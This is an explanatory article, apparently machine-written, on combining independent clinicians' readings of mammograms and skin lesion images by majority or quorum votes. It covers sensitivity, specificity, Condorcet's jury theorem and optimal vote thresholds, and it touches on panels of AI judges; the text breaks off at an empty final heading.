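# Pooling independent readings of skin lesions and mammograms, and what it suggests for panels that rate AI outputs

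## What it means to pool independent readings

Pooling independent readings means having several clinicians examine the same medical image separately, then combining their answers into one diagnostic decision by a fixed rule. The clinicians, or readers, form a panel but don't see each other's answers or meet to settle their differences. Under the simplest rule, the majority rule, the panel calls an image positive when more than half of its readers do. Much of the research concerns close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which may be melanoma, and screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms.

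The idea belongs to a larger literature on collective intelligence, or the wisdom of crowds. In *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019) give as the classic example Francis Galton's finding that the average of many people's guesses at an animal's weight came within 1% of the true figure. A panel can't average "melanoma" and "not melanoma", so it has to count votes, and it can either miss a melanoma or diagnose one that isn't there. Panels that judge whether an AI system's output is acceptable also have to count votes and can also make two kinds of error, so results from medicine may be useful to the people who run them.

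### Two images, two decisions

A dermatologist examines a dark, slightly uneven spot on a patient's back through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and has to decide whether it is a melanoma. If the dermatologist thinks it is, a surgeon cuts the spot out and a pathologist examines the tissue. Otherwise the patient goes home, and if the dermatologist was wrong, the melanoma keeps growing. A second dermatologist with the same training may look at the same spot and decide the other way.

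A radiologist reading a screening mammogram has a narrower decision to make, which is whether to recall the woman (ask her back for further examination). In *PB.42*, an audit at an English screening centre, Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013) showed 36 mammograms with a round mass to six pairs of readers who usually settled disputed cases together. The pairs recalled between 39% and 81% of the women, and all six agreed on only a third of the cases. They differed in the features they saw and in how much weight they gave to things like the woman's age or the position of the mass.

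Those cases were already disputed. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) covers a broader set of 155 mammograms read by 101 radiologists. On 71 of them, two radiologists picked at random had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing, which means that more than a quarter of the readers were in the minority on each. The paper also reports many contested images among 108 skin lesions.

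In routine screening, readers disagree less often overall, but they still disagree often when at least one of them wants to recall the woman. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from England's National Health Service in which two readers judged each woman's mammogram without knowing the other's opinion. The two agreed on 93.6% of the 86,287 women at their first screening, but most of these mammograms show nothing that would worry anyone. At least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 of the women, and for just over half of those (5,542) the other reader did not.

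### Counting the errors

The table compares the first reader's decision for each of these women with what the screening programme later learned about her. The counts come from Quinn and colleagues.

| First reader's decision | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall | 738 | 7,517 | 8,255 |
| No recall | 541 | 77,491 | 78,032 |
| Total | 1,279 | 85,008 | 86,287 |

Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalled, here 58% (738 of 1,279). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader did not recall, here 91% (77,491 of 85,008). The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 9%. Prevalence, the share of all the women who had cancer, was 1.5%.

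The 58% looks worse than it is. Quinn and colleagues count a woman as having cancer if it was found at this screening, before the next one, or at the next one, normally three years later. Of the 1,279 cancers, 387 were found only at the next screening, and some of those may have been invisible, or absent, when the first reader looked. The "no cancer" column also has a weakness, since it includes 4,641 women for whom the researchers had no data from a next screening. Any reference diagnosis (the answer that researchers treat as true) depends on choices like these.

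Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide when disease is rare. The first readers score 90.7% on it. A reader who recalled nobody at all would score 98.5%. Researchers therefore often use measures that give the two groups of women equal weight:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.74.
- Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.49. It is 1 for a perfect reader and 0 for one whose answers carry no information.

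The second is a rescaling of the first, so they always rank readers in the same order. Both also give sensitivity and specificity equal weight. People running a screening programme may well want to weight them differently, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall do very different harm.

### The trade-off a single reader faces

A reader who recalls more women will miss fewer cancers but will also recall more women who don't have cancer. The usual explanation is signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory for family doctors deciding whether to refer a patient for possible lung cancer, and it fits image reading equally well. Each image arouses some suspicion in the reader. Images with cancer arouse more on average, but the two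 ranges overlap, because some cancers look harmless and some harmless shadows look like cancer. The reader says "positive" to any image that arouses suspicion above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless images, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the ranges overlap, no threshold removes both kinds of error.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a reader's sensitivity, on the vertical axis, and false-positive rate, on the horizontal axis, change with their threshold for saying "positive". The curve starts at the bottom left, where the reader never says "positive" and so raises no false alarms but finds no cancers. As the threshold falls, the curve rises to the top right, where the reader always says "positive". Guessing gives a straight diagonal, while a skilled reader's curve bows towards the top left corner,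 where every cancer is found with no false alarms. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that the area under the curve runs from 0.5 for an uninformative test to 1 for a perfect one.

In the simplest version of the theory the two ranges of suspicion are bell curves of equal width, and two numbers then describe a reader:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

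Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. d′ measures how well the reader tells the two kinds of image apart. A d′ of 0 means not at all, and 4 is about as good as anyone gets. c measures how reluctant the reader is to say "positive". It is below 0 for a reader who says it readily and above 0 for one who wants more evidence.

The first readings in the table give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.6. Suppose that d′ stays put and only the threshold moves. At a false-positive rate of 4% the theory predicts a sensitivity of 42%. At the actual 9% it is 58%, and at 20% it would be 76%. The curve flattens, in other words, and each further cancer costs more. Going from 9% to 20% would mean recalling roughly 9,500 more women without cancer in order to find about 230 more with it. (The calculation treats many first readers as if they were one person, so it illustrates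 the shape of the curve and no more.)

Two readers can therefore sit at different points on the same curve, or one can have a better curve. Kostopoulou and colleagues note that instructions and incentives can move a doctor's threshold, while discrimination improves only when the doctor gets evidence that better separates the two kinds of case. Pooling might offer another way to improve, if a panel can reach a higher true-positive rate and a lower false-positive rate than its members do alone. A panel also has a threshold, which is the number of votes it requires for a positive call, and *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-error analysis to the choice of that number.

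### How a simulated panel works

In nearly all the studies, the panels are simulated on a computer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used a typical procedure in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*. They started with a finished study in which 101 American radiologists, each working alone, had read a test set of mammograms and said whether they would recall each woman. The set held 182 mammograms from real screening examinations, with about 92 readings of each, and the researchers knew which women had cancer.

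A program then draws, say, five of the 101 radiologists at random. For each mammogram, it looks up the answers those five have already given, counts the votes for recall and applies the voting rule. It compares the panel's decisions with the women's true status to get one sensitivity and one false-positive rate for that panel, then draws another panel. Wolf and colleagues drew 2,500 panels of each odd size up to 15 (odd sizes rule out ties) and averaged the results. They sampled because 101 radiologists can form some 79 million different panels of five. When a voting rule needed tuning, they tuned it on a random half of the mammograms and scored it on the other half to avoid overstating its accuracy.

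Studies of skin lesions follow the same plan with small variations. In one data set, 40 dermatologists each judged the same 108 images, and the tissue diagnosis served as the correct answer. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes panels of three to eight people who name a disease instead of voting yes or no. The disease with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. The program that forms these panels draws with replacement, so one person's answer can count more than once.

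In this design, the scores for single readers and for panels come from the same answers to the same images, so any difference between them comes from the pooling, not from better readers or easier cases. Researchers can also try dozens of pooling rules and panel sizes with almost no extra work, which no hospital could do.

The simulation shows only how the votes would have fallen if every reader had answered exactly as they did alone in a test. No panel met, and no patient was treated differently. A radiologist who knows that four colleagues will also vote might look less carefully, and a simulation cannot detect that. In *Making better decisions in groups*, Bang and Frith (2017) call this tendency social loafing and note that it grows when people think their own contribution is dispensable.

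In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) applied the method to X-rays of the lower spine and acknowledged further limits, including overlap between panels. They had 13 readers, and any two panels of nine drawn from those 13 share at least five members, so 250 simulated panels are far from 250 separate pieces of evidence.

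Another is prevalence. Serious abnormalities appeared in 16.7% of their X-rays and, on the stricter definition, about 30% of their magnetic resonance images, well above the rates in ordinary practice. Higher prevalence makes a positive call much more likely to be correct. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, 9% of the recalled women have cancer when prevalence is 1.5%, but 74% would if prevalence were 30%.

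The reference diagnosis can be unreliable too. For the magnetic resonance images, it was the verdict of two experienced specialists, with a third to decide when they differed. Tissue is more reliable evidence, but a pathologist has to interpret it. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* reports on 792 cases. The local pathologist disagreed with the dermatologist's impression in 221 of them and a panel of expert pathologists disagreed with it in 264, so the dermatologist's apparent error rate depends on whose reading of the tissue is used as the reference.

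### Separate answers and discussion

Doctors have long made decisions in groups, at case conferences and on ward rounds, and these meetings are also called collective intelligence. Radcliffe and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of group decisions in clinical work outside radiology and pathology. In eight studies the participants reached their answer by talking, in six they answered alone and someone combined the answers afterwards, and one study compared the two processes. The processes have different strengths, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does. None of the 15 studies reported how the decisions affected patients.

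The case for keeping readers apart is that people in a room influence each other for reasons unrelated to the image. Bang and Frith recall Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants had to say which line matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 40% of the time, although they could see the right answer. Groups also dwell on information that everyone already has and neglect what only one member knows, and junior members keep valid worries to themselves. A vote among people who have not spoken avoids these problems, but readers with the same training may still misread the same cases.

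Discussion also has advantages. Bang and Frith report that 10–20% of people working alone solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with about 70% of groups that discuss it. A majority vote among the individuals would nearly always have been wrong. Talking helps here because one person who sees the solution can explain it and the rest can check the explanation. It is less clear that a radiologist can argue a colleague into seeing a faint shadow as a tumour, though pointing out an overlooked feature surely helps sometimes.

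In much of Europe, two readers judge each breast screening mammogram separately, and where they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader decides. Wolf and colleagues argue that a voting rule is more transparent than such discussions and saves specialists the time of meeting, but their data did not let them compare voting with discussion on the same mammograms. The study of spine images also left that comparison to future research.

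## Choosing how many votes should decide a case

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. It gives conditions under which a majority vote is right more often than any one member of the group. Doctors often don't meet those conditions, because they are seldom equally prone to misses and false alarms. A panel may then do better with a quorum rule, under which a case is positive if the share of positive votes reaches a threshold chosen in advance. Majority rule is a quorum rule with the threshold just over half.

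### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Condorcet assumed that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so that knowing one voter was right doesn't help predict whether the others were. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right increases as voters are added, approaching 1.

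With three voters the arithmetic is short. The majority is right if all three voters are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1−p) each:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1−p)

If each of three voters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Kirstein and v. Wangenheim (2010), in *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error*, write the majority's accuracy as p + p(1−p)(2p−1), where p is each voter's accuracy. The second term is the gain over a single voter, and it is positive only when p is above one half. Five such voters reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%, so each extra pair adds less than the pair before.

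When p is below one half, the same term is negative and voting does harm. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports a 2026 experiment in which one language model checked AI agents' coding work against written criteria, nine times over. On the fifth of the criteria where the model was usually wrong, a single answer was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of seven answers only 2.4%. (The researchers sorted the criteria using the same nine answers, so part of that decline is built in.)

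### Two ways of being wrong

The weak point for medicine is the single number p. For the English first readers described earlier, p would be their plain accuracy of 90.7%, which is the average of their sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

p = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With p at 90.7%, Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority of nine independent readers would be wrong about 6 women in 10,000. But a majority vote of nine readers with 58% sensitivity would miss about 32% of the cancers. At a prevalence of 1.5%, those misses alone come to about 47 women in 10,000.

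Marshall and colleagues base their objection on this. They give each voter two accuracies, one for cases with the disease and one for cases without it, and show that the theorem holds as stated only when the two are equal or lie on the same side of one half. Kirstein and v. Wangenheim had made the two-error objection nine years earlier, and they point out that Condorcet himself thought the more serious kind of error might deserve a different quorum. Philosophers also have a version of the theorem that allows for two errors. It requires each judge to be right more often than not when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). That version is sound, but it doesn't help a panel whose members fail the requirement for one of the two kinds of case. For such a panel, Marshall and colleagues propose changing the number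 of votes needed to decide a case.

### Where the threshold has to lie

Suppose every reader has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, and the panel calls a case positive when the share of positive votes reaches q. Marshall and colleagues' condition for a panel to improve on its members in both respects is

f < q < s

The reasoning uses the law of large numbers, which also gives the limit in Condorcet's theorem. If readers vote independently, the share of positive votes tends to get closer to s as readers are added when the case has the disease, and closer to f when it does not. A useful reader says "positive" more often when the disease is there, so s is larger than f. With a threshold between f and s, a large enough panel will almost never misclassify a case.

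The number of readers needed depends on how much the vote share varies from case to case. With n readers, its standard deviation is √(s(1−s)/n) on cases with the disease and √(f(1−f)/n) on the others, where s is the readers' sensitivity and f is their false-positive rate. If s is 0.45 and f is 0.10, nine readers give standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.10, so the two ranges of vote shares overlap considerably. With a hundred readers, the standard deviations fall to 0.05 and 0.03, and the ranges barely overlap.

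If the threshold is above s, a large panel calls nearly everything negative, because even diseased cases get too few votes. If it is below f, the panel calls nearly everything positive. A threshold of one half lies inside the gap only if sensitivity and specificity are both above one half, as the philosophers' version of the theorem also requires.

All this assumes that readers' errors on a given kind of case are independent, and in practice they usually are not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority vote of nine AI judges was 72% accurate, compared with the roughly 94% predicted if their errors were independent. The calculations below still assume independence, so they show the most that voting could achieve with such readers.

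### Nine cautious readers

Nine dermatologists with the rates just mentioned would each recognise 45% of melanomas and raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless spots. They would be cautious about saying "melanoma" but far from guessing, since they would say it four and a half times as often for a melanoma as for a harmless spot.

The chance that at least k of the nine vote "melanoma" on a real melanoma is the sum, for every j from k to 9, of

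C(9, j) × 0.45^j × 0.55^(9−j)

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j readers out of nine. Replacing 0.45 with 0.10 and 0.55 with 0.90 gives the chance of a false alarm. The last two columns of the table apply the results to 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas.

| Votes needed | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Melanomas missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reader alone | 0.45 | 0.10 | 55 | 90 |
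| 1 of 9 | 0.995 | 0.61 | fewer than 1 | 551 |
| 2 of 9 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 4 | 203 |
| 3 of 9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 15 | 48 |
| 4 of 9 | 0.64 | 0.008 | 36 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 0.38 | 0.001 | 62 | 1 |

Under the majority rule, the panel almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses more melanomas than one dermatologist working alone. With the same readers and votes but a quorum of three, it misses about a quarter as many melanomas as the lone dermatologist and raises about half as many false alarms.

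Plain accuracy would hide the difference completely. Out of 1,000 lesions, the panel gets about 63 wrong under either rule.

Three votes out of nine can be enough because a cautious reader's "yes" is stronger evidence than their "no". A "yes" from one of these dermatologists multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4.5 (0.45 divided by 0.10), while a "no" multiplies them by only 0.61 (0.55 divided by 0.90). Three yeses and six noes together multiply the odds by about 4.7. The majority rule treats a "yes" and a "no" as equal and opposite, so it loses some of the information in these readers' votes.

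The condition f < q < s guarantees an improvement only for large panels. In the table's panel of nine, one vote is a share of 0.11 and two votes are a share of 0.22. Both shares lie between 0.10 and 0.45, yet with either quorum the panel raises more false alarms than a single reader. For a panel of realistic size, the actual rates have to be calculated, as they are here.

### When a majority makes the panel worse than its members

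These dermatologists recognise fewer than half of the melanomas, so adding more of them makes the majority rule worse at finding melanoma. Its sensitivity falls to about 16% with 99 readers and approaches zero as more are added. With a quorum of one third, the same 99 readers would find about 99% of the melanomas, with practically no false alarms.

Marshall and colleagues work out what happens to overall accuracy. When readers are cautious in this way, a very large majority panel is right about every healthy case and wrong about every diseased one, so its accuracy approaches the share of healthy cases. That is lower than a single reader's accuracy whenever prevalence is above

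f / (f + s)

which for the nine dermatologists is 18%. Below that prevalence the large panel scores better than its members on accuracy, but only in the way that a reader who never recalls anyone does.

Readers who say "positive" too readily create the opposite problem. In one of Marshall and colleagues' simulations, 70% of cases are positive, and false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Someone deciding alone does best by leaning towards "positive", which gives a sensitivity of about 0.91, a false-positive rate of about 0.64 and an accuracy of about 75%. A large group of such people voting by majority calls everything positive and is right 70% of the time. If the group requires 75% of the votes to call a case positive, its accuracy approaches 100%.

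Another of their simulations goes against the pessimistic half of Condorcet's theorem. A false alarm counts as ten times as bad as a miss, and 70% of cases are again positive. Each person is so reluctant to say "positive" that they are right only about 41% of the time, so by Condorcet's reasoning they should not vote at all. But their sensitivity is about 0.17 and their false-positive rate about 0.03, and a threshold of 3.5% positive votes falls in the narrow gap between the two. With that threshold, a large enough group is almost always right. A real panel could hardly use it, because it would need hundreds of members with independent errors, but the example shows that low accuracy alone is no reason to reject voting.

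### What a threshold implies about costs

Requiring three of the nine dermatologists' votes instead of four would find 21 more melanomas and cause 40 more false alarms, or 1.9 for each extra melanoma. Requiring two instead of three would find another 11 melanomas and cause another 155 false alarms, or 14 for each extra melanoma. Three votes is therefore the right threshold for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is between 1.9 and 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad should require two. Whoever sets the threshold is making a judgment about how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm, even if nobody has discussed it.

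In general, the panel should say "positive" when the votes shift the odds of disease far enough to outweigh the cost of a possible false alarm. If k of n readers vote "positive", that means

(s/f)^k × [(1−s)/(1−f)]^(n−k) > R

R = [(1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm] / [prevalence × cost of a miss]

*The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the general rule, which also covers voters of unequal ability. A reviewer told Marshall and colleagues about this work and pointed out that it gives the exact best threshold, while their own condition gives only a range. If sensitivity equals specificity and R is 1, the formula reduces to "more than half the votes". This agrees with a proof in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) that majority voting minimises errors when both answers are equally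 likely and every voter has the same accuracy, above one half, whichever answer is correct.

The right quorum depends on prevalence as much as on how bad each kind of error is. If 1.5% of the lesions were melanomas instead of 10%, and the dermatologists read them the same way, three votes would be the right quorum only for someone who considered a miss between 14 and 102 times as bad as a false alarm. Rarer disease therefore seems to call for more votes. Marshall and colleagues recommend the opposite, a threshold below half when the disease is rare or false alarms are especially harmful.

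The reason for the readers' caution explains how the two recommendations fit together. Marshall and colleagues assume that each reader has already adjusted for the prevalence of disease and how bad each kind of error is, as a sensible person would under signal detection theory. Where disease is rare, such readers demand strong evidence before they say "positive", and their sensitivity may drop below one half. Requiring a majority as well applies the same caution twice. In the simplest version of the theory, a lone reader would do best with the nine dermatologists' rates when R is about 2.3. At a prevalence of 10%, that means treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. With the same R, the formula gives a quorum of three.

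Kirstein and v. Wangenheim add a result about panels that insist on a majority anyway. If sensitivity and false-positive rate are both below one half, or both above it, there is a best panel size, and going beyond it does harm. For these dermatologists, with a miss counted as four false alarms, the best majority panel has five members. Its errors on the 1,000 lesions cost as much as 245 false alarms, compared with 310 for one reader alone and about 107 for nine readers with a quorum of three. (By this measure a majority of nine, at 249, still beats the single reader. It would stop doing so if a miss were more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.)

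Marshall and colleagues conclude that majority voting is usually suboptimal, but how often this is true depends on how hard the task is. Their map of decision problems assumes a d′ of 1, which means that the two kinds of case are hard to tell apart. At that d′, well-adjusted readers have both accuracies above one half only when R is between about 0.6 and 1.6. At a d′ of 2, the range widens to about 0.14 to 7.4, and majority voting is suitable for many more problems.

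### Setting the threshold and testing it

A panel can apply the majority rule without knowing anything about its members, which Wolf and colleagues list as the rule's main practical advantage. To choose a quorum, a panel needs at least its readers' average sensitivity and false-positive rate, which can be estimated only from cases with a reference diagnosis. The majority rule's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the same two rates are needed to find out whether a majority will help or do harm.

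Sometimes the rates show that the choice hardly matters. The American radiologists in Wolf and colleagues' study had an average sensitivity of 0.762 and an average false-positive rate of 0.336. One half lies comfortably between them. The researchers set their quorum midway between the two rates, which at these averages is 0.55. In a panel of five that means three votes and in a panel of nine it means five, exactly as under the majority rule. (Results for those panels come later, with the other mammogram studies.)

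In other cases the number of votes required matters a lot. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge whether feedback on students' computer programs was valid. The models were very reluctant to flag feedback as invalid. Most flagged less than a quarter of the invalid items, while passing more than 96% of the valid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting items with at least four flags caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. The researchers could choose four only because people had already labelled some of the feedback. The improvement was modest, and lowering the threshold further could not have caught invalid items that no model flagged.

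A vote threshold chosen because it did best on one set of cases will probably do less well on the next, partly because it suited chance features of the first set. The risk is greatest when few of the cases have the disease. If the set has ten melanomas, missing one more lowers the panel's sensitivity by ten percentage points.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures this effect for a depression questionnaire, where the cut-off is a number of points rather than votes. The researchers drew many small samples from a large database, chose the best cut-off in each and compared its apparent accuracy with the figures for the whole database. The chosen cut-offs overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 2.2 points in samples of 500 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Specificity was off by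 less than one point at all three sample sizes.

Testing the threshold on cases that weren't used to choose it removes this bias, which is why Wolf and colleagues split their mammograms in half. It doesn't protect against changes in how readers judge cases. Radiologists working through a test set full of cancers may say "recall" more readily than they would in routine screening, so a threshold chosen on that set could be too high for routine use. The test cases should therefore resemble the ones the panel will see, including in the proportion with disease.

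## Measured gains for skin lesions

A 2015 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, led by Ralf Kurvers, tested the majority and quorum rules on 16,029 readings of skin lesions from two data sets. In the first, 40 experienced dermatologists each read the same 108 images. In the second, 82 people with varying experience each read at least 110. With the most accurate diagnostic method, single readers in the first data set had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17. Simulated panels of three, voting by majority, had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.14.

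There were 27 melanomas in that set. A reader working alone missed between four and five of them on average, and a panel of three missed between two and three. Among the other 81 lesions, false alarms fell from about 14 to about 11. A single reader can't reduce both kinds of error by moving a threshold. d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.4.

### Where the 108 lesions came from

The images belong to the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, an online study held from July to October 2000 to standardise how dermatologists describe what they see through a dermatoscope. The organisers selected lesions from the files of hospitals and clinics. A professional photographer checked every image for focus, brightness and contrast, and only excellent ones qualified. The images were 768 by 512 pixels, which is small by today's standards. Each lesion had to measure less than 14 by 10 millimetres so that readers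 could see its whole surface. Pathologists reviewed the tissue, and the organisers planned to include only lesions whose diagnosis the pathologists considered unequivocal.

The organisers wanted some textbook examples and some lesions that looked ambiguous under the dermatoscope. Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, report that all the lesions, even the textbook examples, had looked doubtful to the naked eye and that surgeons had removed them. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, reused the data and give a prevalence of 25%.

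The readers were also a select group. The organisers invited 51 specialists, and the 40 who took part all had at least five years' experience with the dermatoscope. Each first worked through 20 training lesions and learned the right answer after each one. For each test lesion, they decided whether it had grown from pigment-producing cells and, if so, whether it was a melanoma. They made the second decision using four methods. Pattern analysis, which produced the figures above, is an overall judgement based on the lesion's textures and local features. The other three (the ABCD rule, the Menzies method and the seven-point checklist) use shorter lists of features, such as asymmetry or the number of colours.

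Argenziano and colleagues measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between readers was 0.55 for diagnoses by pattern analysis. When readers saw 20 of the lesions a second time, their agreement with their own earlier diagnoses was typically 0.85. A second dermatologist therefore adds information that a second look by the first dermatologist mostly doesn't. The readers agreed even less about most individual features than about diagnoses, with a kappa of only 0.21 for blotches.

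### What a panel of three gains

If three readers with these average rates made independent errors, a majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.08. The actual panels' sensitivity was very close to 0.92, but their false-positive rate was well above 0.08, probably because many of the dermatologists misjudged the same harmless lesions.

Pooling three readings improves negative answers more than positive ones. A "not melanoma" from one of these dermatologists lowers the odds of melanoma to about a fifth of what they were, while the same answer from a panel of three lowers them to about a tenth. A positive answer multiplies the odds by about 5 if it comes from one reader and by 6.5 if it comes from the panel.

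These rates describe diagnoses, but a dermatologist may want a lesion removed even without thinking it is a melanoma. Argenziano and colleagues also asked the readers what they would do about each lesion. On average, the readers would have removed 94.8% of the melanomas and monitored another 4.4%, although they had called only 83.7% of them melanoma. They also judged that only 46.4% of the benign lesions could be left in place.

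The rise in sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.91 therefore overstates how many more melanomas would be treated if a panel made the decision. Individual readers' decisions about whether to operate already have a sensitivity of about 0.95, so a vote could raise it only slightly. A vote could do far more to reduce unnecessary surgery, but the measured gain there was smaller than theory predicts.

### Larger panels and the best single reader

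Panels of more than three did better still. According to *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the 2015 study, accuracy levelled off at around ten readers. Argenziano and colleagues had earlier counted the votes of all 40 of their readers. The majority recognised every melanoma with pattern analysis and all but one (96.3%) with each of the other methods.

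A perfect score on 27 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 87%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The score also doesn't count false alarms.

Pooling helped with all four diagnostic methods. With the three shorter methods, single readers were about as sensitive as with pattern analysis, but their specificity was 12 to 13 percentage points lower. Their false-positive rate was therefore nearly 0.30, and the midpoint between that rate and their sensitivity was about 0.56. Because this midpoint is above one half, a quorum slightly stricter than a majority may work better in a large enough panel.

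The average reader is a fairly low bar, and a hospital might prefer to ask its best dermatologist. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, three opinions were enough to outperform the best individual, but the detailed results are more mixed. The majority rule beat the best reader with only some diagnostic methods. The quorum rule did better. Depending on the method and the threshold, it either had lower rates of both missed melanomas and false positives than the best reader, or found more melanomas with little or no increase in false positives.

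The majority rule can be useful even though it did not beat the best of 40 readers. The top scorer on a test with 27 melanomas was probably lucky as well as skilful, and would probably do a little worse on the next set. To rely on that reader, a hospital would also have to identify them before the test, which the majority rule does not require.

### Readers with less experience

The second data set in the 2015 study came from an internet test of a three-item checklist: asymmetry, an irregular pigment network, and blue-white structures. The test had 165 lesions, of which 49 were malignant. The researchers used the answers of the 82 participants who had read at least 110 of the lesions. Sixty were dermatologists, and the rest included family doctors and medical students. Here too, panels of three or more had a higher true-positive rate and a lower false-positive rate than the average reader,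 under both voting rules.

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* tests less experienced readers on a much larger scale. The researchers built an online game with a leaderboard, in which players had at most 25 seconds to assign each image to one of seven disease categories. Over a year, 1,245 people completed at least one round of 30 images, and the analysis covers the 4,216 images with eight or more readings.

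The 37 players who reported more than ten years' experience with the dermatoscope counted as experts. The other 1,208 were classed as "nonexperts", who included both beginners and doctors who had used the instrument regularly for over five years. Of everyone who registered for the game, 44% were board-certified dermatologists. Too few experts had seen each image for the researchers to form expert panels, so all the panels in the table consist of nonexperts.

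| Who decides | Names the right disease | Sensitivity for malignant lesions | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One nonexpert | 58.6% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Four nonexperts | 64.9% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Eight nonexperts | 68.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.0% | 85.8% |

A panel of eight nonexperts named the disease as well as one expert did. The panel did less well at deciding whether the lesion was malignant, which matters most to the patient. It was a little more sensitive than the expert but raised clearly more false alarms. Single nonexperts scored 1.37 on d′, which accounts for both sensitivity and false alarms, while the panel scored 1.58 and single experts 1.71. Pooling eight people therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between single nonexperts and single experts.

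The way the votes were counted may have limited the panel's accuracy. The researchers took the disease with the most votes as the panel's answer, then checked whether that disease was malignant. If three of eight players choose a mole, two melanoma, two basal cell carcinoma and one intraepithelial carcinoma, the mole wins, although five players think the lesion is malignant. A panel deciding whether to operate would do better to count all the malignant votes together.

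Drawing players with replacement also meant that the same person could be counted more than once in a panel. A simulated panel of eight contains answers from about five different people on average when an image has only eight readings, and about seven when it has 25, which is close to the average in this study.

The gain differed between diseases. Panels of three nonexperts were more sensitive than a single expert for melanoma and blood vessel lesions, but it took five to surpass the expert on basal cell carcinoma and seven on a group of harmless growths that includes seborrhoeic keratosis. Larger panels also did better on the other three categories (ordinary moles, dermatofibromas, and actinic keratosis with intraepithelial carcinoma).

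Answer speed made a surprisingly large difference to accuracy. The researchers compared each answer time with the player's own average and treated quick answers as confident ones. Single nonexperts named the right disease in 61.4% of their quick answers and 51.9% of their slow ones. Eight slow answers pooled together were right 59.3% of the time, hardly better than a single nonexpert's quick and slow answers overall.

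Panels of eight quick answers had a sensitivity of 78.3% for malignant lesions, compared with 73.1% for single nonexperts. But single nonexperts already reached 77.6% when they answered quickly, with higher specificity than the panels (81.6% against 79.0%). Most of the apparent benefit of pooling therefore comes from leaving out slow answers. People also tend to answer quickly when the image is easy, so leaving out slow answers tends to leave out difficult cases, which a clinic can't do. Pooling quick answers did help with the harder task of naming the disease, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 68.4%.

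### One vote by 120 dermatologists

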